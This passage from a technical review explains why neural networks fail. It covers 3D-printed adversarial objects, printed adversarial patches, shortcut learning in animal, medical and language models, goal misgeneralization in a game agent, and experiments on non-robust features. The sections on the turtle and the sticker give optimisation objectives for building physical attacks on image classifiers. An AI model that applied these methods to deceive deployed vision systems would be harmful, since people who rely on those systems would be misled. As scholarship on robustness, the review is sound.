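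The figures for the simulated objects are averages. Most of the textures worked in nearly every pose, but a minority did much worse. Solid objects needed larger perturbations than flat images, and in general a perturbation must be larger to work under a wider range of conditions. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are noticeable, although people can still tell what the object is.

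Somebody walked around the printed turtle and baseball, photographing them from different sides and heights, so the 100 viewpoints are varied but not a random sample. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photos, although labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), describes this as happening "at every viewpoint", and the story is usually told that way. Still, the network recognised a turtle in only two of the 100 photos, even though any of ImageNet's five turtle classes would have counted as correct.

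When the network did not label the turtle "rifle", its most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". Similarly, when it did not label the baseball "espresso", it chose "coffee" or "bakery". The search had targeted only "rifle" and "espresso", so the textures seem to have produced features that related classes share, not just raised one output. Researchers disagree about what those features are and whether the network should have learned them. In labsix's photos, the network classifies the turtle as a rifle even against underwater scenes, and the baseball as an espresso even in a baseball mitt.

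The experiment answered Lu and colleagues' question by showing that a single object could fool a network from most sides and in varied light. It did not show that their optimism about cars was misplaced, because Athalye and colleagues tested one classifier, whose weights they had, and did not test road signs or a program that detects objects in a scene. Their simulated poses covered every rotation, but the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, Athalye says that the work "clearly shows that something is broken with how neural networks work". The announcement also says that the team had no evidence of anyone using such objects in the real world, and that disguising something like a bomb this way would be extremely difficult, partly because airport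 scanners use X-rays.

Later attacks need smaller changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes flat printouts, photographed with a phone, whose pixels had changed by at most 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. In many of the tests, the network got none of them right.

### The sticker

A few months after the turtle, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the alteration be discreet. They reasoned that many systems run without anyone checking each picture, and that a person who did notice a strange sticker might take it for art. An adversarial patch is a visible printed image, placed in a scene, that makes a classifier report a chosen class. Brown and colleagues computed theirs with a variant of EOT:

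$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l} \bigl[ \ln P(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t)) \bigr]$$

$A(p, x, l, t)$ is the photo $x$ with the patch $p$ rotated or resized according to $t$ and pasted at location $l$. For the turtle, the average runs over views of one object. For the patch, it also runs over random locations and a collection of unrelated photos, so the solution cannot depend on what else is in the scene. The patch objective drops the turtle's penalty on visible difference, and the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. An attacker who needs the patch to look harmless can limit how far it differs from a harmless image, and a version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

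In the best-known demonstration, VGG16, another standard ImageNet network, classified a photo of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table next to the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

That is a single scene, and VGG16 was one of five networks on which Brown and colleagues had optimised the sticker. They also ran a more systematic digital test. For each patch size, they pasted patches at random places into 400 randomly chosen photos. A patch optimised on four of the networks also fooled the fifth, so an attacker does not need access to the network under attack, though the patch then has to be larger. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. It was far less effective than the optimised patches, so the sticker's effect can't be explained just by something toaster-like being in the scene.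 The results were weaker outside the laboratory. In a phone app whose network they had never used, the printed sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to the setup of image classification. A photo may contain several things but has only one correct label, so in their view a network must learn to detect the most salient one, and the patch is much more salient to the network than any real object. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, interpret the patch similarly, as a "deep net toaster" that overrides everything else in the picture. The control fits this account, but Brown and colleagues did not measure salience separately from the network's answers. Without such a measurement, calling the patch "more salient" means little more than that it determines the network's answer.

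The account predicts that a detector, which labels each object in a scene separately, should report a toaster where the sticker is and still report the banana. Lee and Kolter's experiments partly support this. When they used an older method that makes the detector respond to the patch itself, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still found the other objects. But when they optimised a patch to increase the detector's errors on everything in the picture, the detector's score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 40.9 to 7.2, even though the patch did not have to touch an object to stop the detector from finding it. So competition for a single label may well explain the toaster sticker, but patches can fool a model without it.

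### The wolf and the turtle compared

Researchers caused both errors deliberately. Ribeiro and colleagues chose training photos in which snow distinguished wolves from huskies, then tested the classifier on unaltered photos. Athalye and colleagues used an already trained network and changed only the object in front of the camera. The wolf classifier will therefore mislabel huskies on snow even when nobody intends it to, while the turtle error requires someone to compute a texture for that purpose. Unaltered images rarely produce this kind of targeted error by accident. In the EOT tests, they were classified as their randomly drawn target class about once in 10,000 tries.

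The turtle's texture does not appear in ordinary photos, whereas snow is common in them. The attack also did not need any link between turtles and rifles in the training photos, since the same method pushed ten objects towards 20 random classes each. The texture may still be built from faint patterns that occur in real photos of guns, and explanations of adversarial examples differ mainly on this point.

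Anyone can see snow, and many of the students in the wolf experiment thought of it unaided, but a person may notice odd markings on the turtle's shell without seeing any resemblance to a rifle. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how well people can guess the network's answer. They showed participants three views of each of 106 simulated objects made with EOT and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen, its actual choice or a random alternative. They report that 83% of participants did better than chance, a figure that counts a participant who was barely above chance the same as one who was always right. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that participants agreed with the network on 59.55% of the objects on average, where guessing would give 50%.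 This is about five extra objects out of 53, with example photos of both classes on the screen. People evidently pick up something, perhaps a colour or a curve, but they hardly see a rifle. Zhou and Firestone remark that the sticker, by contrast, "looks quite like a toaster", which makes the weak result for the picture of a real toaster more striking.

Ordinary photos can reveal that the wolf classifier relies on the background, as long as they don't all resemble its training photos. A photo of a wolf on grass and one of a husky on snow are enough to make a developer suspect it, and a developer who thinks of the background can find such photos without altering anything. Ordinary turtle photos would not have revealed the rifle error, because the network classified the unaltered print correctly every time. Adding random noise wouldn't have helped much either. Szegedy and colleagues describe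 adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture seldom finds, so a tester has to search for them using the network's responses.

Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless group the two failures together. They treat an adversarial attack as a test on data unlike the training data, chosen as the worst case for one particular model, and attribute adversarial examples "at least partly" to shortcut learning. Whether the turtle is an example of shortcut learning depends on whether a texture computed to fool the network counts as a change of conditions. Remedies for the two failures can conflict. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, examined 20 networks trained on adversarial examples to resist them and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks do.

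## The view that networks use whatever cue predicts the label

Geirhos and colleagues group the wolf with the turtle because they think many of deep learning's failures share one cause. Their examples include a captioning network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Amazon's hiring tool still favored men after its developers removed applicants' names, because it could infer sex from the names of women's colleges. The language model BERT picked the right argument more often than chance by checking for the word "not". In each case, training rewarded the network for predicting a label, an unintended cue predicted that label, and the network used the cue.

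On this view the training worked. Geirhos and colleagues write that such networks do learn and do generalise, only not "in the intended direction". They suspect that the same is true of all learning systems, and tell of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. (Their source for the rats is a personal communication from the 1990s.)

### Four levels of decision rule

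They define a shortcut by sorting decision rules according to the tests that a rule passes. Each set contains the next:

$$\text{all rules} \supset \text{rules that fit the training data} \supset \text{rules that also pass the ordinary test} \supset \text{intended rules}$$

A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but is not an intended rule. In the problem of the stars and moons, the levels look like this:

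| Kind of rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures under changed conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by position |
| Intended rule | works | works | works | Go by shape |

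The results in the last column depend on which conditions the tester changes. If the tester moves the shapes but keeps their sizes, a rule that counts white pixels still passes, so it looks like the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people usually have clear expectations.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. Any network that does well on its test and badly elsewhere seems to qualify, but a network can fail on blurred photos because the blur has destroyed the evidence. To show that a network relies on a particular cue, an experimenter has to change only that cue and see whether the network's answer changes. The studies below approximate this to varying degrees. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests make sense for improving models, but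 a collection of them can't show how common shortcuts are.

### Places, backgrounds and textures

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well a network recognizes animals in unfamiliar surroundings. They used photos from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild and which heat or movement triggers, because each camera keeps the same background and no photographer chooses the shot. The 57,868 photos covered 15 classes of animal at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception v3 network on photos from ten places, then tested it on photos taken there on other days and on photos from nine new places. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones.

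Cropping the photos to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. Removing most of the scenery helped at both, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Cameras, lighting and angles also differ from place to place, and the experiment did not vary these separately, so it shows that the network depended on something local but not what that was. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* is better known for its example of a commercial recognition service that missed or poorly labelled cows on a beach. Bell and Wang cite it for a classifier that tells cows from camels, but its evidence about cows is three photos in an opening illustration. *WildIng* (2026) combines the paper's camera-trap photos with photos from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

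In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photos into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, then cut out the main object and pasted it onto the background of another photo. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds predict the label.

Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of composite images to test whether ordinary networks use the background. In one set, each object was pasted onto a background from a photo of the same class. In the other, the background came from a photo of a random class. Both sets have the same traces of cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy must come from what the background shows. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks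 trained only on the nine classes tested.

Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects could be paired with a background that made the network report the background's class, but an object counted if any background in a large pool had this effect. The most effective insect backgrounds fooled a network on at most 52% of the other objects, and most backgrounds did so much less often. They also say that about 35% of photos require the background for a correct answer. They counted a photo if the network classified the original correctly but failed on both the background alone and the object on a random background, or succeeded on the background alone and failed on the object on a random background. In either case the random background may have misled the network, so the original background was not necessarily required.

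Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared reliance on shape and texture, which are properties of the object itself, unlike background cues such as snow and grass. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

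ResNet-50 can learn to use shape. After training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. It had not needed shape to classify ordinary photos. A modified ResNet-50 that could not relate parts of an image more than 9 pixels apart still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photos. The same design, trained and tested on repainted photos, managed 10.0%.

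Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, and that it also contained colour and pieces of outline. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy 20 people and a range of networks retained.

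| Share of ordinary accuracy that remained | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Picture cut into 9 tiles and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Picture cut into 36 tiles and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the form of small parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the treatments were not equally strong, the results can't show whether texture or shape matters more.

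The dispute does little to weaken the broader view, which doesn't require the cue to be texture. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photos, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. If networks use whatever predicts the label, the cues should differ between collections in this way.

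### Chest X-rays and tissue slides

The medical studies tie a network's success to a particular cue more closely than the animal photos do. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a hospital system in Indiana. They trained a neural network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together.

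They report the network's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What ranked the X-rays | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The network | New patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| The network | New patients from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
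| The network | New patients from the NIH only | 0.733 |
| The network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| The hospital's name, with no X-ray | New patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, pooled | 0.861 |

Arithmetic explains the surprisingly high value in the last row. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. If we draw one of each at random, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH about 73% of the time, and ranking by hospital orders the pair correctly. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The total is 0.73 + 0.125, or about 0.86.

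Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. People who retell this result usually mention a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the researchers' maps suggest that many other regions also revealed the hospital.

They then varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one cohort both hospitals had that rate, and in the others one hospital's rate was far higher, up to 9.9% against 0.1%. A network trained with roughly a tenfold difference did better than one trained on the balanced cohort when tested on new patients from the same two hospitals, but the advantage did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital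 as a cue, since the cohorts differed only in how well the hospital predicted the disease.

The shortcut seems to have inflated the pooled score more than it harmed the network's performance. In Indiana, the pooled network's AUC of 0.815 was no worse than those of networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725). But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all three figures are imprecise.

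DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme design from early in the pandemic. Developers had taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a collection from 408 positive X-rays, found in journal figures and on websites, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. A network trained on this collection lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also performed much worse on the first collection.

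X-rays usually carry a small marker showing which side is left or right, and the marker's style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. At least for this pair, the network's prediction depended strongly on the marker.

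The same study shows that testing a network at another hospital can understate its dependence on shortcuts. The patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both collections. A network that relies on position therefore still benefits from it at the new hospital, so its accuracy drops less.

More careful collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But shortcuts remain a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *Ensuring medical AI safety*,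 also from 2025, describes how a network for detecting skin cancer can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless, because plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions. In 2026 researchers were still building tools such as *RoentMod*, which edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

The hospital cue also persists in larger medical models. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of tissue images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) looks at the 50 images that a model represents as most similar to a given one, and compares how strongly they share its cancer type with how strongly they share its medical centre. Cancer type outweighed medical centre in only one model, Virchow2.

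*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that the centre could be identified from the representations of nine of the ten models in that study, with 93 to 99% accuracy. This does not prove that the models' diagnoses depend on the centre, but the classification errors were not random, and the researchers traced them to misleading similarities between pictures from the same centre. A later comparison of 20 models, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises, found none fully robust, although models with more training data tended to do better. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) still treated the problem as open and retrained ten models to reduce it.

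The claim that networks use whatever predicts the label fits these models only loosely. Much of their initial training uses no diagnostic labels, so the centre can affect the representation before the models are trained to predict a diagnosis.

### Sentences and a video game

In language inference, a network predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. In MNLI, a standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a network could classify those correctly with another shortcut, based on the word "not".

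A test called HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs for which the overlap rule always answers "yes" and is wrong half the time. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four networks, including BERT, had scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS they were nearly always right when the correct answer was "yes", but when it was "no" their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the rest on two of the three types of pair, but it was never right when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right, but they did about equally well on both answers, so they were evidently not following the overlap rule.

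Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues infer that it failed on HANS because training on MNLI did too little to make it use that distinction. When they added 30,000 new pairs of the HANS type to the training data, about 8% more, BERT did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Avoiding the shortcut therefore did not lower accuracy on the ordinary test, unlike in the wolf example, where the snow rule scored higher. BERT is small by today's standards, and larger language models may behave differently.

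Programs that learn from rewards instead of labels can confuse cues too. In the video game CoinRun, an agent (a program that chooses actions) starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

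An agent that ignores the coin may still get it, because the coin often lies on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline that simply headed right got the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard agent did only 3.63 points better, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, its success rate of almost 60% could easily be mistaken for evidence that it was partly pursuing coins. Varying the coin's position very slightly during training was enough to correct the agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level.

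### When is context a shortcut?

Context is often good evidence, although much of this research treats its use as a fault. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one camera-trap photo look at the frames before and after it. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it handled changed backgrounds much better but became less accurate on ordinary photos. A network that uses backgrounds is therefore the better choice for photos that resemble the ordinary ones.

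Bell and Wang challenge each of the usual reasons for calling a cue spurious. One reason is that the cue is irrelevant to the task, but they argue that relevance depends on the choice of label, not on the picture. Their example is an ImageNet photo labelled "tench", in which an angler poses with a fish. The angler is irrelevant to naming the fish but essential to describing what is going on. They also question whether a cue is spurious because a person would not use it, since findings about human vision rest mostly on participants from rich Western countries and do not always hold elsewhere, and developers in medicine often hope to do better than people.

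The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious is that it fails on new data. Bell and Wang reply that no correlation holds under all conceivable conditions, so by that standard every correlation would be spurious. Researchers must have particular conditions in mind, but they rarely name them. For example, a cue may still predict the label in another city but not on another continent.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, people also use context, but their judgments suffer much less when it is missing. The networks Xiao and colleagues tested often changed their answers when the background changed, even with the object in full view. This difference doesn't show that the networks reasoned badly. In the wolf example, even the best possible combination of the two cues mislabels a husky on snow, because snow is such strong evidence in that collection. The network is right to rely on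 snow for photos from the same source. The fault lies in the mismatch between the collection and the photos the network is later used on.

A causal account tries to say in advance which correlations should survive such a move. Bell and Wang attribute it to a 2019 paper by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, who want a model to use only stable correlations and call the others spurious. The changes that count are "valid interventions", which alter how the data arise but leave the outcome alone. Leading a husky from grass onto snow is one, since it remains a husky. For the wolf example, we can write the requirement as

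$$P_e(\text{wolf} \mid \text{feature}) = P_{e'}(\text{wolf} \mid \text{feature})$$

for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ that valid interventions can produce. Snow fails, because the probability of "wolf" given snow is 0.95 in the collection and 0.5 after the shift. The animal's appearance passes. A photo that looks like a wolf shows one with probability 0.9 in both.

This account gives the makers a reason other than habit to prefer the animal, but it has limits. Suppose a region has 100 wolves and 900 huskies. The animal rule, still right 90% of the time, now labels 90 wolves and 90 huskies "wolf", so a wolf-like appearance indicates a wolf with probability 0.5. How well even the intended feature predicts the label therefore changes when the classes become more or less common. The account excludes this case because a change in the number of wolves is a change in the outcome, yet the hospitals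 in Zech's study differed in how common the outcome was. Bell and Wang add that the causal structure is almost always unknown in practice, so someone still has to decide which interventions to allow for.

Even a stable correlation can be unacceptable to use. Posts that mention minority groups are more often abusive than other posts, because those groups are frequent targets of abuse. A filter that relies on such mentions will flag innocent posts by and about these groups for as long as the correlation holds.

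The pneumonia network shows that a cue's value depends on how the network is used. If someone had to sort a mixed pile of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital would be legitimate and valuable evidence. It cannot help a doctor at Mount Sinai rank patients who are all at that hospital. For that doctor the relevant AUC is 0.805, and the pooled figure of 0.931 is misleading. At a third hospital, a patient's score might rise for no medical reason because the X-ray resembles those from Mount Sinai.

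Shortcuts are related to the label in the data, so the common description of them as signals unrelated to the task is wrong. A cue unrelated to the label would not raise a network's score on the ordinary test. Snow, the hospital and word overlap all carry information about the label in their collections, as did the copyright tag by which one well-known classifier recognised horses. These cues are unrelated only to what the makers meant by the label, which was the species, the state of the lungs, or whether one sentence implies another.

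Training favours some predictive cues over others, often the easier ones, so the claim that networks use "whatever cue predicts the label" is too strong. But when two cues are equally predictive, the photos and labels alone don't determine which one is intended. The developer has to supply that information, for example with pictures of huskies on snow or sentence pairs in which the words overlap but the meaning differs.

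## The view that adversarial perturbations are real patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extend the idea of shortcut cues from visible ones, such as snow or a marker on an X-ray, to patterns that people cannot see. They argue that ordinary photos contain faint patterns that reliably correlate with particular classes, and that a network has no more reason to use ears or a tail than an equally predictive faint pattern. On this view, an adversarial perturbation works by overwriting one class's patterns with another's. Two of the researchers, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, had earlier helped make the turtle in the turtle-and-rifle case.

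On this view, the turtle and wolf errors are the same kind of failure, in which a classifier relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training photos but that its makers never meant it to use. The turtle's other wrong labels, such as "revolver" and "holster", fit this account. But Ilyas and colleagues tested it on flat photos with tiny perturbations, so applying it to a 3D-printed object is an extrapolation.

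### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label $y$ coded as +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\bigr] \geq \rho$$

The left side multiplies the feature's value by the label and averages over the data. It is positive when the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the link survives an attack:

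$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Bigr] \geq \gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to $x$, and "inf" takes the worst case over that set. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

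An invented example shows how a pattern can be both informative and invisible. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each number is on average 0.002 above a midpoint in photos of cats and 0.002 below it in photos of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.1 (one standard deviation). Guessing the animal from a single number is right only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 numbers shrinks the random variation to 0.0018, and guessing from this average is right 87% of the time. As a feature, the average has a usefulness of 0.74. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.004 toward the other animal's average, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, changes the usefulness to −0.74 and cuts the accuracy to 13%.

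Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a feature in a similar way from real photos of trucks and frogs. None of the simple patterns Goh started with was both useful and fragile, but the sum of many weak, fragile patterns was both.

By these definitions, snow is a robust feature because no small perturbation removes it from a photo. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

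Training for accuracy can even give a fragile feature more weight than a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud of points. For example, suppose two independent measurements describe each photo. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only the second is right 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses both, gives the second 40 times the weight of the first, and is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can move each point by 0.2, this classifier's accuracy drops to about 9%, while a classifier that uses only the first measurement still gets 79%.

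A move of 0.2 counts the same toward the attacker's limit in every direction, but it is a fifth of the data's standard deviation along the first measurement and four standard deviations along the second. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch causes the classifier's vulnerability in their model. They also prove that adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against it, makes the classifier rely less on the fragile direction, even though that direction is useful.

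### Learning from photos that look mislabelled

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which a network learned from photos that seemed to have the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network $C$. For each training photo $x$ they picked a target class $t$ and searched for a slightly altered version that $C$ would assign to $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

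$L_C(x', t)$ is the loss of $C$ when the label is $t$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. They then labelled each altered photo with its $t$, trained a new network from scratch on these pairs, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes, and with a subset of ImageNet whose classes they had merged into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and turtles. On CIFAR-10 the limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, or about two steps out of 255 per color value if the change is spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photos with wrong labels.

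They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each photo got a random target, so its visible content had almost no connection with the label. In the other, every class got the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer". The visible content then predicts the label perfectly, but a network that learned from the shape of the animal would call every cat in the test set a deer.

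| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The second figure is ten points lower than the original but still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The original networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newer set of test photos that other researchers had collected to check CIFAR-10 results.

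The ImageNet accuracy mostly reflects how well the network recognises dogs. Of the 203 ImageNet classes in the subset, 118 are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test photos are spread evenly over those classes. This imbalance doesn't explain the result, though, because neither way of choosing targets favoured the label "dog".

The network trained with fixed targets could learn either a faint pattern that would lead to right answers or an obvious one that would lead to wrong answers. To see which it had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against the shifted labels, under which "deer" counts as correct for a cat. As a control, they repeated everything with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on fragile patterns.

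| Network for which the perturbations were made | Agreed with the true label | Agreed with the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the new network relied mostly on the patterns that people cannot see, whereas in the control it relied mostly on what people can see.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that this result rules out a simpler explanation, that the perturbations only exploit quirks of the first network that have no connection with real photos. If that were true, a new network trained on the altered photos would learn to look for the same quirks and would do no better than guessing on ordinary photos. Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works through useful features, or that the data alone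 cause them.

The argument seems sound within its scope. But the experiment measures what a network can learn from the faint patterns when the visible ones mislead it, not how much an ordinary network relies on the faint patterns when both agree.

### Photos rebuilt without the fragile features

If fragile features in the photos cause the vulnerability, removing them should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. Nobody can list these features and delete them one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers in that network's second-to-last layer, on which it bases its answer. For every training photo $x$ they started from an unrelated photo and changed it step by step to solve

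$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The adversarially trained network represents the result, $x_r$, much as it represents $x$. The new image keeps the label of $x$, and anything left from the unrelated starting photo has no systematic link to that label. The third row below gives the results of ordinary training on this "robustified" set. The last row is a control that used an ordinary network as the filter when rebuilding the photos.

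| Training | Ordinary test photos | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on robustified photos | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control photos | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the photos made the network much harder to fool, so no part of the usual training recipe is enough by itself to cause vulnerability on every dataset. But the network was still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, and later tests with other attacks suggested that the gap was even larger.

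Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested such networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy in one case was about 12% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Crawford and colleagues allowed 8 steps and measured 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues conclude that data may not be the only source of vulnerability.

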